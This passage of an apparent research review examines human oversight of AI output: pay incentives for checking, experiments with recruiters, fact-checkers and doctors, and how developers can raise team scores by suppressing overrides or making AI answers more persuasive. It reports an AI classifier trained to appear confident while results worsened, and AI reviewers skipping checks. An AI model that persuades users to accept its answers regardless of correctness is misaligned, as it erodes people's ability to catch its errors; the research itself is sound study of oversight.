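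Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A rational manager may therefore limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results.

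Yin and colleagues prove that the problem is not limited to one pay scheme. They assume that the worker knows the AI's error rate and the payment rule, that she always catches more errors when she puts in more effort, and that payments are never negative. If pay is linear in the number of correct results and the worker is risk-neutral, keeping her effort above a given level costs at least C/p per task, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Paying only for a random sample of her work does not help, because her effort has no more effect on a sampled task than on any other.

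The general theorem covers every payment rule in which pay depends only on which results are correct and never falls when one more is correct. These rules include bonuses for overall accuracy and schemes that compare a worker's answers with other people's. For a risk-neutral worker, the expected payment must be at least C log(1/p), which also grows without limit as p approaches zero. This bound is much weaker, because when p falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, 1/p grows a hundredfold while log(1/p) only about doubles.

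The gap between the bounds leaves room for cheaper schemes. If an employer pays nothing for individual answers and a bonus of 49 for a flawless batch of 100, a risk-neutral worker will also catch 20% of errors at p = 0.02. She earns the bonus about one time in five, so the expected cost is about 0.1 per task instead of 9.84. If the error rate falls to 0.002, the expected cost for a batch of the same size rises to about 1 per task. Yin and colleagues treat the number of tasks as given. An employer might limit the cost by enlarging the batch as errors become rarer, but the worker's whole income would then depend on completing a thousand tasks without an error, and someone would have to verify all of them.

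The ban on negative payments also matters a lot. At p = 0.02, a fine of 10 for each wrong result gives the person the same incentive as a reward of 10 for each correct one. Base pay of 0.18 per task would cover her expected fines and effort. Professional liability and the threat of dismissal work somewhat like this. But the fine has to grow in proportion to 1/p, so with a very reliable AI the person would face a tiny chance of a ruinous penalty. Many people would refuse such a job, and others could not pay the fine.

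Two other remedies change the tasks instead of the pay. Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which contain a deliberate AI error and carry a bonus for catching it, so the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI errs on its own. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. To see the effect of this in the worked model, suppose an AI with p = 0.02 makes all its errors in a tenth of the tasks, and the person knows which tenth. The error rate there is 0.2, so she catches 20% of the errors and adds 0.004 to the average score, ten times as much as when the errors could be anywhere. The fixed cost of 0.001 also no longer stops her from checking.

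### How closely real checking follows the models

People do respond to the costs and rewards in these models, though less neatly than the equations suggest. In Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a rational person accepts an AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

If saving the effort of solving a task is worth a tenth as much to someone as being right instead of wrong, and she would be right 85% of the time, she should accept the answer of an AI that is right 76% of the time. The effort she saves is worth more to her than the nine percentage points of accuracy she loses.

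Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of pay on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images and could accept the AI's label or choose their own for each one. With ordinary pay for correct labels, participants accepted the AI's label about half the time. They were fairly selective, accepting 73% of labels on images where the AI tended to do better than people and 22% where people tended to do better. Other groups could earn the same maximum, but part of it came as a bonus for labeling images correctly themselves. Acceptance fell to 13% when the bonus applied to every image, and to 20% when it applied only to images on which the AI was unsure.

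This is a large change in behaviour for a few pence per image, but accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% with ordinary pay, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" an image only to collect the bonus, then giving the AI's answer. People chose to solve an image and then matched the AI 45% of the time with the bonus on every image, and 17% of the time with ordinary pay. These rates overstate the gaming, since someone who honestly solves an image will often agree with a correct AI.

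Higher stakes may also make people less willing to rely on the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. When advice was available, they also answered correctly more often if money was at stake. This fits the role of R in the worked model, although participants answered questions with optional help rather than inspecting finished work.

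Models differ on how effort falls as an AI improves. In the worked model, effort declines smoothly until the fixed cost makes it drop to zero. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead finds sudden switches between doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. In that model, a better AI can also lower a worker's success rate. Suppose a worker is right 75% of the time by hand, is no good at checking, and cares 14 times as much about a correct result as about the effort of producing it. When the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating would save her 1 unit of effort but lower her chance of success by 10 points, a loss she values at 1.4 units, so she works by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, the loss is worth only 0.7 units, so she delegates and her success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

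Huang and colleagues use one clinician's chest X-ray readings to show how to fit the model to real records. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time per case. The model would predict this small loss of accuracy in exchange for a large saving of time. But a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate parameters, not as a test of the theory.

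*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a different pattern, based on the mathematics of searching for a hidden object. Each extra minute of checking adds less to the chance of finding an error than the minute before. A well-informed worker therefore checks until the risk of a remaining error falls to a fixed threshold, however good the AI is. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with later if missed, the threshold is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker cuts her checking from about 12 minutes to 4, and the finished work contains as many errors as before. The team score would stay at 99.15% while the human contribution fell from about 9 points to 1.

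Lijo tested some of this with AI reviewers instead of people. A version of Claude Sonnet checked drafts that each contained nine figures from company filings. Its instructions said that looking up a line took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It checked nothing in three quarters of reviews when the error rate was 2%, and checked every line in all reviews when the rate was 10% or above. This resembles the abrupt switch in the worked model more than the gradual decline in Lijo's own model. Because the reviewer was following times written into its instructions, the result is weak evidence about how tired or distracted people behave.

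Even with the right incentives, people would still have difficulty catching rare errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same cells. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people answer "no" more readily when a target is rarer. If this effect carries over to checking AI output, the same effort catches a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, and the human contribution shrinks even faster than p².

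Everything so far assumes that people know how often the AI errs. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) ask what happens when they don't. In their model, a worker divides limited time between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because she spends the time she saves on more projects. This is a good reason to check less, and a score per task would miss it. If she overrates the AI, she takes too little care, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

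When Lijo told the AI reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told them the true rate, they let none through. In his model, believing that an AI is ten times as reliable as it is adds about 34 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with the extra errors, while believing that it is ten times less reliable adds only about 7 minutes.

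A person can hardly know the AI's error rate without checking its drafts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, she would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. An update to the AI could change the rate the next day, and if she had stopped checking, she would have no way to notice.

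## Whether people add anything to the AI in experiments

In theory, a person who checks a good AI adds little to its score, and experiments suggest that she often lowers it. People usually do better with an AI than without one, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. To compare tests with different scales, they use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. In their October 2026 run, uplift, the difference between teams and people alone, was g = 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy, the difference between teams and the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.35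 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, teams would score about 8 points more than people alone and about 5 points less than the better partner alone.

The synergy figure is based on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The other nine tenths of the comparisons cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI.

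AI agents do almost all the work of this meta-analysis and repeat it as new studies appear. They follow citations to and from every included paper, which had produced 15,495 records by October. They kept 2,403 of these after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers. A paper qualified if it was in English, had passed peer review, and measured performance with and without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and call this a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company re-examine a sample. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers.

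The negative result for synergy seems fairly robust. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments but remains clearly below zero. The uplift figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers mainly publish their successes.

Comparing a team with its better member is a slightly harsh test, though. If a person and an AI are equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment was probably lucky, and the team will tend to score lower even if working together does no harm. This matters most in small experiments with evenly matched partners.

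Negative synergy also doesn't always mean that the person lowered the AI's score. If a person scores 0.80 alone, the AI scores 0.60 and the team scores 0.75, synergy is −0.05 but the marginal human contribution is +0.15. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 74 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, found an uplift of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. On average, teams beat their better member when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, teams scored below it, so people lowered its score.

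Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good guide to a particular task. In the 2026 data, uplift was larger when the AI was stronger than the person, presumably because the person had more to gain by copying it. Both uplift and synergy were higher when the person and the AI divided the work, though teams that do so may also be doing different kinds of task. Uplift was also larger when the AI gave explanations, and online crowdworkers benefited less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested these factors one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and treat them as ideas for future experiments.

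People might add more if researchers gave them a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 studies included conditions with feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

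When the AI also explained its answers, the contrast was sharper, and synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need to see some results before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. But the 0.30 figure comes from just 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

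Feedback can also raise the score by teaching people to defer to the AI. Berger and colleagues analyzed task-by-task data from three studies and found that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This brings synergy up towards zero, but people would have to correct some of the AI's errors to bring it above zero.

### The fact-checking experiment

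A team's average score can hide the fact that the person helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated the two kinds of cases in an online experiment, then used the results to decide who should handle which cases.

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each one, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and more accurate estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, so participants could look up things it could not. The researchers had calibrated its estimates, so about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true.

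In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. But they did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident. When the AI gave a probability of 57%, following it would have been right 57% of the time, and people were right about 64% of the time. When it gave 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to follow it.

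Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to find the best division of labour. The AI should decide alone whenever its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest with the estimate in view. The second stage tested this policy and four others on new participants, who judged eight statements under each:

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
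| People | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Nothing | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The exact estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%. People's marginal contribution was −1.0 point when they had the last word on every statement, but +1.6 points when the same kind of people, working with the same AI, decided only the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from sending each case to the right partner rather than from the partners working on it together.

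Agarwal and colleagues traced the wrong decisions mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that people would have gained 1.7 points by giving their own evidence its proper weight, but only 0.1 by doing the same for the AI's estimate. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Amateurs and professionals may therefore need different remedies.

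Participants also tried less hard when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. However, this reduced their accuracy only slightly, and the first-stage results implied that hiding or blurring the AI's estimate would not help. This counts against the idea that an organization should weaken its AI to keep people alert, at least for work like this.

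In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the result would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. They ran the model on 5,000 of the statements but recruited no new participants, assuming that people would respond to an estimate of a given strength as they had in 2024. The model alone scored 86.4%. They projected that people who saw its estimates and decided every case would score 83.0%, and that the best division of labour would score 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of cases.

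On the same 5,000 statements and by the same method, people who decide every case with GPT-4o's help score 74.1%, and GPT-4o alone scores 73.3%. Switching from GPT-4o to the other model raises the team score by about 9 points, but the amount people add to the AI's own score falls from +0.8 to −3.4 points.

The remaining benefit from people, less than half a point under the best policy, is probably an overestimate. People could have resolved many of the statements GPT-4o had trouble with by searching the web, which it could not do. GPT-5.6 Sol has already searched the web, so the statements it still has trouble with are likely to be hard for people too. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the database's official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held throughout, the model's real error rate would be about 5% rather than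 13.6%, leaving people even less to correct.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua used 181 professional recruiters to test his theory that better AI makes people careless. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, judging them on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's actual score. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

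He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or with one that always gave the correct answer. Each recruiter's instructions included the AI's accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision and AI advice from the fifth onwards. The main analysis covers the remaining 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

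Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of three of the groups from the paper's main table. The same calculation gives the fourth:

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of recruiters who used it | Marginal human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | +0.4 points |
| 85% | 74.4% | −10.6 points |
| 100% | 84.8% | −15.2 points |

Dell'Acqua emphasizes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the stronger one. The gap in simple accuracy is one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. He also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, the chance falls to 5% or 6%, depending on the statistical controls. He reports registering both measures in advance. Collins understood that the registration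 gave priority to the confidence measure, but he could not check because the registration was not yet public.

The evidence on effort is stronger, though it fits the theory only in part. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, 19 with the 85% AI and 30 with the 75% AI. The weaker AI therefore slowed them down, while the better AI made little difference. If good advice had made recruiters less attentive, those without any advice should have spent the longest. Perhaps recruiters with the weaker AI needed the extra time to decide whether to disagree with doubtful advice. The number of sections that recruiters opened in each application hardly differed between the groups.

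Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. The better one was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the weaker one to have performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people hardly distinguish 75% from 85%, and that some of these words produced the effect. If so, an employer could keep recruiters alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without making it worse. He is more confident about the results for time and effort.

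These doubts do not affect the comparison with the AI alone. Recruiters who used the 85% AI scored more than 10 points lower than they would have by accepting all its advice. Those with the perfect AI knew from their instructions that its recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time. They still went against it on about 15% of applications, and were wrong each time. In this group, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones because they relied more on their own judgment.

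### Medical trials that report all three scores

In recent trials, doctors using an AI have tended to score below the AI alone, at least on written cases, even though their training lets them recognize many errors and should make them better than amateurs at improving on an AI.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, then the AI summarized where they agreed and differed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, were asked to list up to three diagnoses for difficult cases. Doctors in one group could revise their lists after seeing suggestions from GPT-5. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment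 of Medical AI* describes an older trial by Goh and colleagues, in which half of the 50 physicians could use a language model alongside their usual resources.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, clinician gives her opinion first | 75% | 82% | 90% |
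| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The collaborative system helped clinicians considerably, and their scores were not statistically distinguishable from the AI's. The trial therefore gives no sign that clinicians improved the AI's answers, though it doesn't show that they made them worse.

In the kidney trial, the doctors rarely accepted bad advice. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The loss came from rejecting good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of them (48%). Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's suggestions, were also less accurate than those of doctors who worked without AI (25% right, against 37%). They may have put less thought into these answers because they knew help was coming, though the trial did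 not test this.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real questions to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance, and the score counted both harmful actions and necessary ones that a plan left out. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those without it but lower than leading models alone. Those with access exchanged fewer than two messages with GPT-5.4 on average and left out many of its good suggestions.

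Wu and colleagues then calculated how each physician's plan would have scored if she had added all of the assistant's suggestions to it. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the assistant's. The physicians had therefore thought of useful things that the assistant missed, even though they scored lower than the best models.

The scoring of these plans may exaggerate both the AI's lead and the value of combining them. More than 80% of the severe errors by AI systems were omissions, so longer plans have an advantage. The score also ignored the financial cost of unnecessary tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that physicians' agreement with clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after they reviewed AI advice. It warns that models can do well on such measures by being as complete as a checklist,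 while doctors usually write short notes about what matters most. This objection applies less to the kidney trial, where each doctor could list only three diagnoses.

Doctors can also trust AI too much, and even a doctor who rejects half of its good suggestions may still accept bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

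### How stopping overrides raises the score

In these experiments, an override is any decision in which the person gives an answer other than the AI's. If f is the share of all cases in which an override fixes an error and s is the share in which it spoils a correct answer, then

T = A + f − s

The marginal human contribution is f − s. Dell'Acqua's figures allow a rough estimate of both parts. Recruiters departed from the 85% AI on about 26% of applications and ended up 10.6 points below it. For both to be true, they must have fixed about 8 decisions in every 100 and spoiled about 18. (The same sum for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors, which is hard to believe of people who are right 72% of the time alone, so these figures are only approximate.)

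A developer who wants a higher team score from these recruiters has two very different options:

| | Errors fixed per 100 | Right answers spoiled per 100 | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters as they were | 8 | 18 | about 74% |
| Recruiters who never override | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Recruiters who make only their good overrides | 8 | 0 | 93% |

The last row requires discernment, the ability to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. It gives the highest score, but nobody has shown how to teach recruiters to tell their good overrides from their bad ones. The developer could much more easily stop all overrides by hiding the button for disagreeing, making disagreement tedious, or presenting the AI's advice more confidently. The team score would rise by more than 10 points, and recruiters would no longer catch the 8 errors per 100 that they used to catch.

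The same problem affects how researchers interpret synergy. If a later run of the meta-analysis finds that average synergy has risen from −0.35 to zero, people may have become better at working with AI, or they may have stopped disagreeing with it. An evaluator can tell these apart by counting f and s separately, which requires a record of the AI's answer before the person changes it. A rise in f means that people's contributions have improved, while a fall in s improves the result but doesn't show that people are contributing, since s would also be zero if the AI worked alone.

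A fall in s can still reflect real skill if the person has learned which of her hunches to distrust and keeps acting on the others. A fall in s while f holds steady would be a sign of this.

### Whether the person should step aside

Collins concludes from the recruiter experiment that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention. He notes that researchers who study statistical prediction often find that a good algorithm improves a person's judgments, but the two together still do worse than the algorithm alone.

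For Dell'Acqua's task, using the better AI alone seems preferable to pairing it with recruiters. The recruiters cost about 90 cents per application and lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. Dell'Acqua's suggestion that the best results may require a lower-quality AI also looks weak by comparison, because recruiters with the weaker AI scored 75.4%, while the better AI would have scored 85% alone. Keeping people involved in such a task needs a justification other than accuracy.

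Dell'Acqua gives two reasons for keeping recruiters that his experiment was not designed to test. Recruiters may know things about a job or a candidate that the software does not, and applicants may learn to game the software. Websites already help people adjust their CVs to pass automated screening. In the experiment, the recruiters judged a single ability from a short file, and the candidates were survey respondents with no reason to game the software. An AI that is right 85% of the time on such files might do much worse once applicants have studied it, and a firm without recruiters would be slower to find out.

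In medicine, Bentegeac and colleagues decline to conclude that AI should replace doctors, because a written case presents tidy information about a single diagnosis and real records do not. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, which found that the models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models reviewed are now out of date, but a lead of 20 points on written cases could still shrink a good deal on a ward, where someone first has to notice which facts are relevant.

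These arguments support keeping people where they have information the AI lacks, but they are a weaker defence of human review in general. A recruiter who sees only the file the AI sees has no private knowledge to add. The biased advice in Jabbour's experiment also shows that a human reviewer does not automatically protect anyone from a flawed system. But when the AI can hardly do the task alone, as with the programming problems that Luo and colleagues selected, removing the person would make no sense.

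The fact-checking experiment suggests a compromise in which the AI handles most cases alone and a person is involved in the rest. With GPT-4o, this beat both full automation and human control of every decision. The approach depends on knowing when the AI's confidence is justified, which Agarwal and colleagues could tell because they had the correct answers for about 42,000 statements. Hospitals and employers seldom have comparable data. A hospital may not learn for years whether a diagnosis was right, and an employer never finds out how the candidates it rejected would have performed.

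Some people would also want a human to make certain decisions, such as whether to release someone on bail, even if that made the decisions less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore work out the best policy without automation, which is to show people all the information the AI has. They estimate that requiring a human decision in every case lowers accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and by 3.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

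## Raising the score by persuading the user to accept

A developer can stop users from overriding an AI by making its answers more convincing. The incentive to do this is strongest when the user also judges the result, but it exists even when an evaluator checks every final answer against the truth. Even then, persuasion can raise the team score without making the AI or the user better at the task.

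### How acceptance affects the team score

Suppose the user either accepts the AI's answer or rejects it and works out her own. She accepts a share r1 of the AI's right answers and a share r0 of its wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, her own attempt succeeds with probability h1 if the AI was right and h0 if the AI was wrong. The team score is then

T = A[r1 + (1 − r1)h1] + (1 − A)(1 − r0)h0

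The first term covers tasks the AI gets right, where the team succeeds if the user accepts the answer or finds a right one herself. The second term covers tasks the AI gets wrong, where the team succeeds only if she rejects the answer and then finds a right one herself.

With A = 0.9, r1 = 0.7, r0 = 0.4, h1 = 0.8 and h0 = 0.5, the score is

T = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.876

| User | r1 | r0 | Right answers spoiled per 100 | AI errors left uncorrected per 100 | Team score |
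|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7 | 0.876 |
| Persuaded to accept everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.900 |
| With perfect discernment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.950 |

Persuading her to accept everything adds 2.4 points each to the team score, uplift, synergy and the marginal human contribution, even though she now accepts every AI error. Perfect discernment would add 7.4 points but, as with the recruiters, is much harder to achieve.

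The score also weights all mistakes equally. Per 100 tasks, persuasion prevents 5.4 spoiled answers but lets through 3 more AI errors. If an uncorrected AI error is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a spoiled answer, persuasion increases total harm even though it raises the score.

### When blanket persuasion pays

Blanket persuasion makes every answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose it raises both acceptance rates by the same small amount d. Each additional right answer that the user accepts replaces an attempt that she would have failed with probability 1 − h1, so the team gains dA(1 − h1). Each additional wrong answer replaces an attempt that would have succeeded with probability h0, so the team loses d(1 − A)h0. Blanket persuasion therefore pays when

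A(1 − h1) > (1 − A)h0

In the example, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.05, so raising both acceptance rates by 10 points adds 1.3 points to the team score. Persuasion would raise the score as long as it increased acceptance of wrong answers by less than 3.6 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

The condition can also be written as A > Ah1 + (1 − A)h0. The right side is the user's score if she rejected every answer and did all the tasks herself, which is 0.77 in the example. If seeing the AI's answers doesn't affect her own attempts, this equals H. So a developer gains from blanket persuasion whenever the AI is better than the person, as it was for the recruiters and most of the doctors in the experiments described earlier.

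Many experiments use questions with two options, where rejecting an answer means choosing the other one. Then h1 = 0 and h0 = 1, and persuading users to accept every answer raises the team score whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

A persuaded user is worse off if the AI is later given unfamiliar tasks. Suppose its accuracy falls to 0.6 and her habits don't change. The original user in the example would score 0.684 and the one who accepts everything would score 0.60, even though the one who accepts everything would have scored higher in a test run at A = 0.9.

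### Early work on explanations and team training

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations could raise a team's score simply by making people defer to the AI, rather than by helping them notice its mistakes as researchers had hoped. They noted that most of the studies supporting that hope used an AI far better than its users, so deferring to it could be enough to improve the score. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87% and the team scored 75%.

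They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument.

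On all three tasks, teams that saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence beat both the AI alone and unaided people. On beer reviews, these teams scored 89%, and teams that also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence alone. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's errors and learned to distrust it.

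Bansal and colleagues also tried including the argument for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but the team score did not improve significantly. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 on which it was less confident, and on 24 of the other 25. Showing its doubts therefore drew attention to seven of its eight errors but also cast suspicion on 18 right answers, which might lead a developer to leave the doubts out.

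In pilot studies, unaided people were right on about 87% of beer reviews. If they were equally accurate whether the AI was confident or unsure, they should have trusted themselves over the AI on the half of reviews where it was unsure, because it was right on only 72% of those. Showing the AI's doubts may not have helped because people found the same reviews hard. If the AI were right 95% of the time even when unsure, omitting its doubts would raise the team score on both halves.

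A companion paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), describes an attempt to train an AI directly for the team's benefit. It assumes a user who accepts a prediction whenever the AI's stated confidence is at least

c = a − λ/(1 + β)

where a is her own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task herself and β is the penalty for a mistake. A correct decision is worth 1. With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, she accepts any prediction with a confidence of 75% or more.

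The training maximized the team's expected utility, which depends on the AI's own probabilities. When the user accepts a prediction, the training score is (1 + β)q − β, where q is the probability the AI gives to the correct answer. With β = 1, a correct answer scores 0.6 at 80% confidence and 0.9 at 95%, although the real payoff is 1 in both cases.

The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. Compared with ordinary training, the new objective raised expected utility in six of the eight cases and lowered the actual payoff in all eight. For hospital deaths, one classifier's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. That classifier also made more high-confidence predictions, which the simulated user would accept without checking. On one of the credit datasets, the classifiers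 instead learned to make only low-confidence predictions.

The study had no human participants, and the researchers treat the mismatch as a technical machine learning problem. But it is an early case in which a measure of team performance improved as an AI became more confident, even though the results got worse. The researchers also warn that accepting confident predictions without further thought could be dangerous in real use.

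### Confident wording and longer explanations

A language model can present the same answer with more or less certainty and with a shorter or longer explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. They measured discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

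The researchers then varied the length of the explanation and the certainty of the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Readers trusted an answer more when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not improve their discernment. Discernment was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and a statement of certainty, a difference that could easily be chance. In terms of the formula, a longer explanation raises r1 and r0 together. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old, and most participants knew little about the subjects.

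The effect of confident wording also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants answered hard geography questions with a model's help. They relied on answers containing expressions of certainty 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. The paper multiplies this reliance by how often a model is overconfident to get the risk that a user relies on an overconfident answer. For GPT-4o, the risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This measure is similar to (1 − A)r0, the share of tasks on which a user accepts a wrong answer.

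Seeing a model's answers may also make users more confident in their own, and confident users have less reason to check again. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that participants' confidence in their own answers rose substantially after they saw a model's answers with its stated confidence.

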